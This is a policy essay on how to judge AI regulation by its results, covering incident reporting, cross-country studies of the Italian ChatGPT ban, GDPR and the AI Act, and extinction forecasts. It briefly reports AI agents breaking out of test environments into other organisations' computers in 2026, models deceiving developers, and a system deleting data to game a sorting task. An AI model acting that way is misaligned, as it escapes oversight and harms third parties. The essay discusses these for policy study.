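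Near misses can reveal a lot about a policy, but officials can easily ignore them, as an accident in Washington shows. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. When investigators looked at older data, Michigan Public (2025) reports, they found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of these events, or about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. No airliner and helicopter collided there in that period, so anyone judging the helicopter routes by collisions would have thought them safe.

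The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, "could have used any time", according to the head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), quoted by FlightGlobal. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB found that the regulator had not analysed the data properly or acted in time, and had ignored recommendations from local controllers. The NTSB included the failure to review routes and available data in the accident's probable cause.

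Near misses can reveal only so much, even when officials pay attention to them. ACSF (2026), an American aviation safety foundation, reviewed several years of voluntary reports from business aviation and found them good for locating where risk is concentrated, but not yet able to show how much it had changed. More reports may mean more danger, or only that crews have become more willing to report. The calculation of P also assumed a known ratio of near misses to disasters, and AI lacks the long history of accidents from which aviation's ratio can be estimated. Some AI disasters might also happen without any smaller versions first.

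Counting near misses also changes the results standard. Nobody was hurt in those 85 close encounters, so a strict supporter of that standard can't call them bad results. They matter because they are evidence of how likely harm was, and someone who judges a policy by that likelihood has already partly adopted the foresight standard.

### What AI incident reports offered in 2026

AI had nothing like aviation's system in 2026. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted way of tracking near misses, and most of the legal duties to report begin only once someone or something has come to serious harm. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe similar gaps. The main rules for developers of advanced models were these:

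| Where | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| California | Death, injury or catastrophic harm in specified circumstances, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
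| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |
| US federal law | No clear duty to report a model that breaks out of its test environment | None |

California's clause on deception is the closest of these to a near-miss rule, since it can apply before anyone is hurt. But it covers only deception that occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

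During 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments several times and got into other organisations' computers. According to Fischer and Presta, none of these breakouts clearly met the American states' thresholds. In Europe, one company reported a breakout. The AI Office found the report inadequate and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the law required the company to report. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

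This is a particular problem for California, because *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. Yet California's officials said one of the year's best-known breakouts fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public learned of the recent breakouts only from independent researchers, government testers, the companies involved and the companies that were breached. Some of this news came late. Fischer and Presta describe one developer that waited a month to tell a government about a breach of its systems, and another that told the public after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked.

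More worryingly, Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after one of the disclosures, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Until then, those firms had seemed to have clean records. In the example of P, three years without a near miss were convincing only because observers would have heard about any that occurred. If they heard about only one in ten, they would need about 33 years to be as confident. Software can't do all of the monitoring, either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

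Most governments are poorly equipped to collect this evidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring risks, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing the reporting process. Federal agencies also published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents. GovAI would go further and require companies to report near misses, including those during training and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the serious ones, and trials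 of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, similar to the protection pilots have in aviation. Bommasani and colleagues add that such systems can reveal harms that regulators had not thought to look for.

Until countries collect incident reports in similar ways, their totals will be a poor guide to which country is safest. A country that starts requiring near-miss reports will suddenly seem more dangerous than a neighbour that requires no reports. Researchers also haven't agreed whether to count the same failure in a thousand copies of a model as one incident or a thousand.

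## Whether differences between countries can be traced to policy

Even if every country counted AI incidents in the same way and kept perfect records for 50 years, people could still disagree about which country had the best policy. To rank policies by their results, they would also need to know how much each policy had affected what happened in its country.

### What a perfect record leaves out

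Nobody can observe what would have happened in a country without its policy, so researchers usually estimate it from another country's results. This works only if the two countries would have had similar results under the same policy.

Countries with different AI policies usually differ in other ways too. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) traces the differences between EU, Chinese and American rules to different cultures, politics and economies. The countries also started from very different positions. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). If American companies are still far ahead in ten years, loose federal rules may have helped them, but they were already far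 ahead. A country with a large AI industry also has more to lose from strict rules, which may be why its rules are loose.

The bias can also make strict rules look worse than they are. A government with good reason to expect attacks may adopt strict rules and still suffer more attacks than its neighbours, just as towns with flood walls tend to have more floods than towns on hills.

Medical researchers deal with such differences by assigning thousands of patients to treatments at random, but nobody can assign AI laws to countries that way. There are also few countries to compare. Prabhakar and colleagues compare only eight jurisdictions. If one of eight otherwise similar countries adopts a strict law that does nothing, it still has a one in eight chance of having the best safety record afterward. Researchers usually want the chance of such a fluke to be below one in 20.

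It is also hard to say which countries are more cautious. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by the law professor Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, tested the common belief that Europe regulates risks more cautiously than the United States. Besides case studies, it used a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000 and compared how strictly each side had regulated them between 1970 and 2004. Neither was consistently more cautious. For example, Europe was stricter about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about fine-particle air pollution and about keeping mad cow disease out of donated blood. Someone who picked a few famous cases could have made either side look more cautious. Comparing "cautious Europe" with "permissive America" may therefore mean comparing reputations rather than policies, and researchers will learn more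 from studying one rule at a time.

Even a single rule may have no clear starting date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements have been taking effect in stages since then, some after lawmakers changed the schedule. Companies that expect a rule may change their plans years before it binds them. If they do, a researcher who compares the years before and after August 2024 will count some of the Act's effects as part of the baseline.

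### When the disaster starts next door

So far, in the example of permissive P and restrictive R, a disaster in one country has left the other unharmed. Suppose instead that half of P's disasters spread to R. For example, a company in P releases a model with few checks, and criminals copy it and use it to shut down hospitals in both countries. R had banned the model, but the attack works there too because R's hospitals use the same software as P's.

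P has a 10% chance of disaster per decade, so R now has a 5% chance of importing one, on top of its 2% chance of causing its own. The chance that R suffers a disaster is

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%

P is the only cause in about 71% of the decades in which R suffers a disaster. R's expected value falls from 2 units to 4 − 6.9 = −2.9, while P's stays at 0 if R's own disasters don't spread. P would therefore have the higher average even over thousands of decades, and an observer might advise R to copy P's policy.

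R should ignore this advice. Under P's policy, R would gain 10 units a decade, but it would have a 10% chance of causing its own disaster and still have a 5% chance of importing one. The total chance of disaster would be 14.5%, and the expected value would be −4.5 units. Strict rules are still R's better choice, and R's record is worse than P's only because of what P does.

Good effects can cross borders too. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes the "Brussels effect", in which international companies follow EU rules elsewhere to keep access to the EU's large market. Chun and colleagues explain that the AI Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. If a company makes a model safer to satisfy the EU and then sells the same model everywhere, Americans benefit as well. Someone comparing accident rates in the EU and the United States would then find no difference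 and might conclude that the Act had achieved nothing.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The best natural experiment so far with an AI restriction took place in Italy. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off access from Italy until 28 April. Hardly anyone had expected the ban, and people in neighbouring countries could still use ChatGPT.

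Economists have mostly studied the ban with a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose Italian programmers' output falls from 100 to 97 during the ban, while French programmers' output rises from 100 to 102. The estimated effect of the ban is (97 − 100) − (102 − 100) = −5. The method allows for lasting differences between the countries, but it assumes that without the ban, Italian output would have changed by as much as French output did.

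Three papers applied this method to programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and they reached three different answers:

| Study | Programmers | Compared with | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | About two weeks | Software releases fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | No overall effect on output |
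| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Output fell by 6.4% |

The 50% drop reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) was small in absolute terms. On an average day, about 2.4% of the users in that part of the study released a version of their software, and the ban cut this by about 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity did not clearly change.

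*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the larger paper that replaced it, found that less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and did better work. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were bad at spotting.

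*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found almost the reverse, that beginners gained the most output from access to ChatGPT. They argue that four days is too short a period because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. This is a fair criticism, although a longer period also gives other differences between the countries more time to affect the results. Some Italians also got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location. Other AI coding tools also remained available throughout.

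Investors' reactions are harder still to interpret. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9% of their stock market value during the ban, relative to less exposed companies and after a comparison with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Because the 9% is a gap between two groups, it doesn't show how much Italian companies lost overall. The gap would be the same if the exposed companies had fallen by 9% and the others had stayed level, or if the exposed companies had fallen by 4.5% and the others had risen by 4.5%. The researchers found no significant change in the Italian market as a whole, and said they could not accurately estimate how it would have performed without the ban.

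None of these studies measured privacy, which the ban was meant to protect. Shortly before the ban, a fault in ChatGPT had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. To get the ban lifted, OpenAI introduced age checks and let people object to the use of their data in training. Bertomeu and colleagues quote the announcement, which promised more rights to "European users and non-users", so French people seem to have benefited from the Italian ban too. A study that compared Italy with France would have missed those shared benefits even if it had measured privacy.

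The ban also lasted only four weeks and began when ChatGPT was four months old. The 6.4% drop in programmers' output in 2023 is a poor guide to how much a similar ban would reduce output in 2026, and the episode provides no evidence of how many disasters a restriction could prevent.

### The missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, offers a longer record. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third. They did not put a value on privacy gains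 that users fail to notice, but they found that apps became less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend.

In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, a reply published by the University of Oxford, Kollnig and Binns (2022) attribute most of the app disappearances to Google. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, which it had never done on such a scale. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple already removed old apps routinely, and its store had no similar drop.

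The fall in new apps is harder to explain away, because Janßen and colleagues found it in Apple's store as well. They also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. But new apps became rarer before the law took effect. Developers could have been planning ahead, or the market could have been slowing down anyway. Comparing these apps with ones from developers outside the EU can't settle which, because the law protects EU residents wherever the developer is based, and Janßen and colleagues say it is difficult to find apps the law didn't affect.

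There is fairly good evidence that the GDPR discouraged new apps, but only weak evidence that it eliminated a third of existing ones. Using the one-third figure to predict the effect of the AI Act would probably mean blaming regulation for apps that Google removed in its own clean-up of its store.

Investment data have a similar problem. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that after the GDPR, European investors made fewer deals with American start-ups as well as European ones. The law may have made American start-ups with European customers less attractive, or the investors may have had other reasons to cut back.

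### Early studies of the AI Act

There are already a few estimates of the AI Act's effects. The broadest is in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), which uses 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study the GDPR, the EU's climate programme and the AI Act. It compares the EU with the United States and also builds *synthetic controls* from data on 33 countries. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of places that did not adopt a policy, with the weights chosen so that, before the policy was adopted, the mix closely tracks the place that adopted it. If the two then diverge, the gap is an estimate of the policy's effect.

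None of the three sets of rules led to an absolute fall in EU patenting, and the EU did better than the United States in AI. Tomić and Dragičević attribute only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending as a share of the economy to the strictness of regulation.

This is useful but limited evidence against the claim that the AI Act has crushed European innovation. Patent applications usually become public about 18 months after the first filing, so data released in February 2026 contain very little from after August 2024, when the Act came into force. The study therefore mostly covers how inventors reacted to the proposal and the years of debate. Patents also measure inventions, not successful products. And the EU paired the Act with large subsidies, including a €43 billion programme for computer chips. Tomić and Dragičević think this combination of rules and money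 encouraged innovation. If they are right, a country that copied only the rules might get a different result.

The EU does worse when measured by new AI companies than by patents, with fewer start-ups relative to the United States after April 2021. But the ChatGPT boom began the following year and drew a lot of money to American companies, which would have widened the gap even without the AI Act.

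In medicine, *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined six years of patent filings, venture capital and approvals of devices that use AI. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the EU announced the Act, although one source showed a difference in averages between EU and other countries. The announcement may have had little effect, or the data may have been too noisy to reveal one. The result can't show what the Act's duties on high-risk systems will do, because those duties do not apply yet.

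All of these studies measure things that strict rules might reduce, such as patents, companies and products. No comparable study counts the accidents that the AI Act has prevented, and such a study would be hard to carry out. The published estimates therefore cover many of the drawbacks of restriction and few of its benefits.

### Sweden's pandemic

Researchers have far better data for comparing countries' Covid policies than for comparing their AI policies. Nearly every country recorded deaths, the harm was large, and governments responded to the same disease at the same time with different policies. Yet people still disagree about what Sweden's results proved.

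In the spring of 2020, most European governments ordered lockdowns. Sweden mainly advised people to work from home, keep their distance and wash their hands. By the end of that year, it had recorded roughly ten times as many Covid deaths per person as Norway and four times as many as Denmark. The Local (2021) reported that Sweden's death toll went on to far exceed those of its Nordic neighbours, and compared with them, Sweden's policy looked disastrous.

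In October 2021 Sweden's Coronavirus Commission, an official inquiry, described the country as average in Europe for deaths in the first two waves and better than most in the third. By the time the commission published its final report in February 2022, Sweden was among the European countries with the lowest *excess mortality* for 2020 and 2021, according to Medical Xpress' *Sweden right not to lockdown for COVID* (2022). Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes above what would be normal, so it does not depend on how doctors in each country record Covid. The World Health Organization estimated that Sweden's rate for those two years was about half of Spain's or Italy's but about twice Denmark's, and that Norway had almost no excess deaths.

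Sweden compares even better when 2022 is included, because Norway, Denmark and Finland had many excess deaths that year, after lifting most of their restrictions. On some calculations, Sweden's excess mortality is then similar to its neighbours' or lower.

| Sweden compared with | 2020 only | 2020–2021 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its Nordic neighbours | Much worse | Worse | Similar or better, on some calculations |
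| Europe as a whole | About average | Among the best | Among the best |

Sweden's neighbours are probably a better comparison than Italy or Spain. Like Sweden, they have good public health care, many people who live alone and a lot of trust in government, so Sweden might have done better than Italy or Spain under almost any policy. But even close neighbours differ. Stockholm's schools were on holiday in the last week of February 2020, and many families came home from skiing in the Alps, where the virus was already spreading. Some of Sweden's first wave may have been due to the unlucky timing of that holiday.

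Neither 2020 nor 2022 is clearly the better end date for comparing countries' pandemic deaths. Stopping in 2020 leaves out deaths that neighbouring countries had only postponed. Stopping in 2022 counts a death in April 2020 and one in December 2022 as the same loss, although the second person lived more than two years longer and had the chance to be vaccinated.

Totals over a longer period are also weaker evidence about the original choice. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reports that Sweden brought in stricter rules during its second wave, including capacity limits in shops and a ban on selling alcohol after 8 p.m. Its neighbours had relaxed many of their rules after the first wave. A three-year total therefore reflects several policies in each country, though people usually cite it to judge the decisions of March 2020.

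The Commission based its verdict on more than the death figures. Its eight experts called the broad policy "fundamentally correct", according to Euronews (2022), partly because Swedes had kept more of their personal freedom than people in many other countries. They also criticised the government for acting too late and not leading clearly enough. At the start of the outbreak, they wrote, "more intrusive measures would have bought time" to consider other steps. The summary by Sweden's Coronavirus Commission (2022) refers several times to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have full evidence of it.

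The Commission did not think Sweden's good position in the European table excused the early delay. This judgment comes close to the foresight standard, because buying time is most valuable when a government knows little. But the Commission's members knew how many people had died that spring, so hindsight bias may have made the case for early action look clearer than it was. They acknowledged that firmer conclusions would need more research and that more time would have to pass.

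The Nordic comparison in 2020 seems to be good evidence that Sweden should have done more at the start. The later totals seem to be good evidence against the prediction that a mostly voluntary policy would leave Sweden far worse off than the rest of Europe. These findings aren't enough to rank the policies as a whole, because that also requires judging how much freedom and schooling are worth compared with lives.

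### Comparisons that could work better

Governments can make their policies easier to evaluate by introducing them in stages. If a rule applies to some companies in January and to others a year later, the second group shows what might have happened to the first without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out plans of this kind for India's data protection law, whose main provisions start in 2026 and 2027. Researchers could compare Indian companies with similar ones in countries whose rules did not change, after checking that the two groups had followed the same trend before the law took effect. Some duties will apply only to companies above a threshold, so researchers could also compare companies just above it with those just below. This comparison fails if companies deliberately stay small enough to avoid the duties.

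The Indian law takes effect just as AI is spreading through the country's businesses, so an evaluation might mistake the effects of AI for those of the law. The paper therefore recommends comparisons with places that are getting the same technology without the regulation. The same advice applies to the AI Act.

American states offer some of the best opportunities to trace differences to policy. They share a currency, a federal government and mostly the same AI companies, but they pass laws at different times. California's law on reporting AI incidents, for example, came before those of New York and Illinois. Comparing states should work well for rules about how local employers, hospitals or schools use AI, but it will work badly for rules about the models themselves. A developer that improves its safety tests for California will probably use the same tests for the whole country, and a model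 built in San Francisco could cause an accident in Texas.

A regulator that can't inspect every company at once could draw lots to decide which to inspect first. The companies inspected early would then differ from the rest only by chance, so researchers could compare the two groups to see whether inspections improved security or incident reporting. The most advanced models have too few developers for this to reveal much about them, but it could work for the thousands of businesses that use AI in ways regulators consider risky.

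The published Bertomeu paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. Any bad news about a company affected both groups, but only the analysts in Italy lost ChatGPT, and they issued fewer forecasts. This comparison gives much stronger evidence of how losing ChatGPT affected analysts than a comparison of the Italian and French economies could give of how it affected the whole economy.

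For the large questions, governments could at least prevent people from choosing the comparison after seeing the results. Before a law takes effect, its sponsors and critics could write down which countries they will compare, which harms and benefits they will count, and when they will stop counting. If Swedes had agreed in March 2020 to compare their country with Denmark and Norway until the end of 2022, they would still have argued about how to interpret the Covid deaths, but neither side could have changed the end date.

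## Whether predictions of harm can be trusted

Such comparisons take years, and a government choosing an AI regime in December 2026 can't wait for them. It has to rely on predictions of how much harm AI will do under loose rules and how much harm strict rules will do. Anyone who applies the foresight standard needs the same predictions, because nobody can judge whether a policy was a good choice without some idea of how likely its possible outcomes were.

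In the example of permissive P and restrictive R, P's policy is the better bet if its chance of disaster is below 8% per decade. Experts' estimates of the gravest risks from AI differ by a factor of 100 or more. Two governments could therefore reason equally carefully but reach opposite conclusions because they trust different experts.

### The argument against extinction forecasts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on any estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for this risk.

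One way to estimate the probability of harm is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing is harder for political events, since Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

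A forecaster can also rely on a theory. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't help predict whether people could control it.

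Without similar cases or a theory, forecasters have to use their own judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions) spent months trying to change each other's minds. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

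| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control. The forecasts are now dated, but the disagreement has lasted.

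### Catching someone who exaggerates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates a *tail risk*, a very harmful event with a low probability. People often trust a forecaster because of such a record.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict many events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly the better forecaster, and they ask how many predictions it would take to show this.

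The *logarithmic score* is a common way to grade predictions. A forecaster who gives an event the probability *q* scores

ln(q) if it happens, and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

and scores closer to zero are better. If a one-in-a-million event fails to happen, as it nearly always will, F scores almost exactly 0 and G scores −0.01. G's exaggeration costs very little each time.

Call G's minimum *ε*, which here is 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the events with a probability below *ε*, which are a fraction *ε* of the total. On those events F's average advantage is also roughly the size of *ε*, so over all events it is roughly *ε*², or one in ten thousand. Luck affects individual scores far more than that. With *N* predictions, the typical error in the average score is about √(0.1/N), and this has to be much smaller than *ε*². The number of predictions required is therefore around

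N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000

The figure is around a trillion under the Brier score, another common scoring rule, which uses the squared difference between the prediction and the result. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect such exaggeration from a forecaster's record.

That conclusion is too strong for tail risks in general. The number is so large partly because F and G predict different events, and either might get the easier set. If they predicted the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if all of those events had a true probability below 1%. Extreme exaggeration is even easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. If the forecaster were right, about three of the events should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did.

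The conclusion still holds for extinction by AI. Nobody can find 300 similar events to test a forecaster on, so a forecaster's record is useless here, whichever scoring rule people use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule may also push estimates up, since a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad score. Narayanan and Kapoor think unsure forecasters will therefore report the higher end of their range.

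The suspicion about who becomes a forecaster is reasonable, but the point about scoring is weaker. Suppose someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero. The logarithmic score rewards them for reporting the average, 1%, which is also the figure a government needs to calculate an expected value. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why people might underestimate the risk. They argue that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom, but that is a political principle and doesn't make the estimates more likely to be too high.

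### Three replies

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that people can estimate an unprecedented event by breaking it into parts that do have precedents. He proposes multiplying the probabilities of three parts, which amounts to this:

P(extinction) = P(AI far more capable than people) × P(its goals conflict with ours, given that) × P(we die out, given both)

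For the first part, a forecaster can look at the tasks on which AI already outperforms people and at how fast the list is growing. For the second, there are many examples of AI systems doing something their makers didn't want, such as one trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data instead because that was quicker. For the third, Tokson points to the species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

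Splitting the prediction into three parts is a sensible way to find out what people disagree about, but it doesn't make the answer much more precise. If someone can only say that each part has a probability between 10% and 80%, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 51%. AI has improved so much since 2024 that the first part is easier to judge, but the third still rests on loose comparisons, such as with native species replaced by invaders they had neither designed nor been able to test.

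Another reply, from forecasters, is that everyone in this debate estimates probabilities, including those who call the risk "negligible", and that a number is clearer than a word. Numbers also let people follow how opinion changes as news arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, after newspapers had continued to publish confident predictions that it would not.

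Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, since wars have many precedents and the question had an answer within weeks. They object only to extinction estimates and support forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects. But numbers make extinction estimates clearer too, which is useful as long as readers treat them as a record of what people believe, not as measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. The strongest objection came from a reader who commented below their essay, asking how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their claim is itself a forecast about extinction, and it has no more support from similar cases or theory than the forecasts they reject. They also recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. The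 reader reasonably suggested that these policies should also do some good if the risk is high. A government that leaves extinction out of its calculations because the estimates are unreliable is in effect treating the risk as zero.

### How the forecasts have fared

The 2022 tournament also included questions with earlier answers. The organisers have now checked 38 of the 172 questions, and they describe the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities that they had given to what actually happened:

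| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Scores on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

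Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and forecasts that give such events no chance look accurate until one happens. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, which is a good reason for governments to consult many forecasters instead of one famous one.

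The most important finding for policy is that forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no clear connection with their beliefs about extinction. The best forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the worst, so the tournament has so far provided almost no evidence about whose extinction estimate to trust.

The institute also tried bringing the two sides together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from different worldviews that go well beyond AI. Even so, each side's answers to these questions can be checked by 2030, unlike its estimate for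 2100.

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger group, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The survey of May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was about harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, so this forecast may soon be tested. They also estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They put it at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. If these experts have underestimated how fast AI will improve, as the tournament's forecasters did, their own answers imply that they should be more worried. But neither their estimates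 of catastrophe nor their hopes for rapid progress, which include a ten-year jump in life expectancy, have ever been tested.

Even a forecast that people can check may not measure what they care about. The experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. People learned a lot from that order about whether governments were willing to intervene, but the forecast is still open because Anthropic had already released both models.

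### Forecasts that depend on policy

A government that knew the total risk of extinction would still not know what to do, because it also needs to know how much each policy would change the risk. The institute asked a question of this kind in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert gave these answers:

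| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from getting round safeguards, and sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

According to these experts, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This is much more useful to a minister than a single estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because a minister who thinks the experts are ten times too worried can divide all the figures by ten and still find that the measures remove most of the added risk.

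But nobody will be able to check the whole table, since only one of these situations can occur in 2028. Even for that situation, an epidemic is very unlikely whether the true chance is 0.4% or 1.25%, so a year without one would shift the odds between those figures by less than 1%. The respondents may also have assumed that a world with compulsory screening would be more careful in other ways, in which case some of the predicted improvement isn't due to the two measures.

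Some of the assumptions behind the table are easier to test, and the experts made mistakes in both directions. Most of them thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

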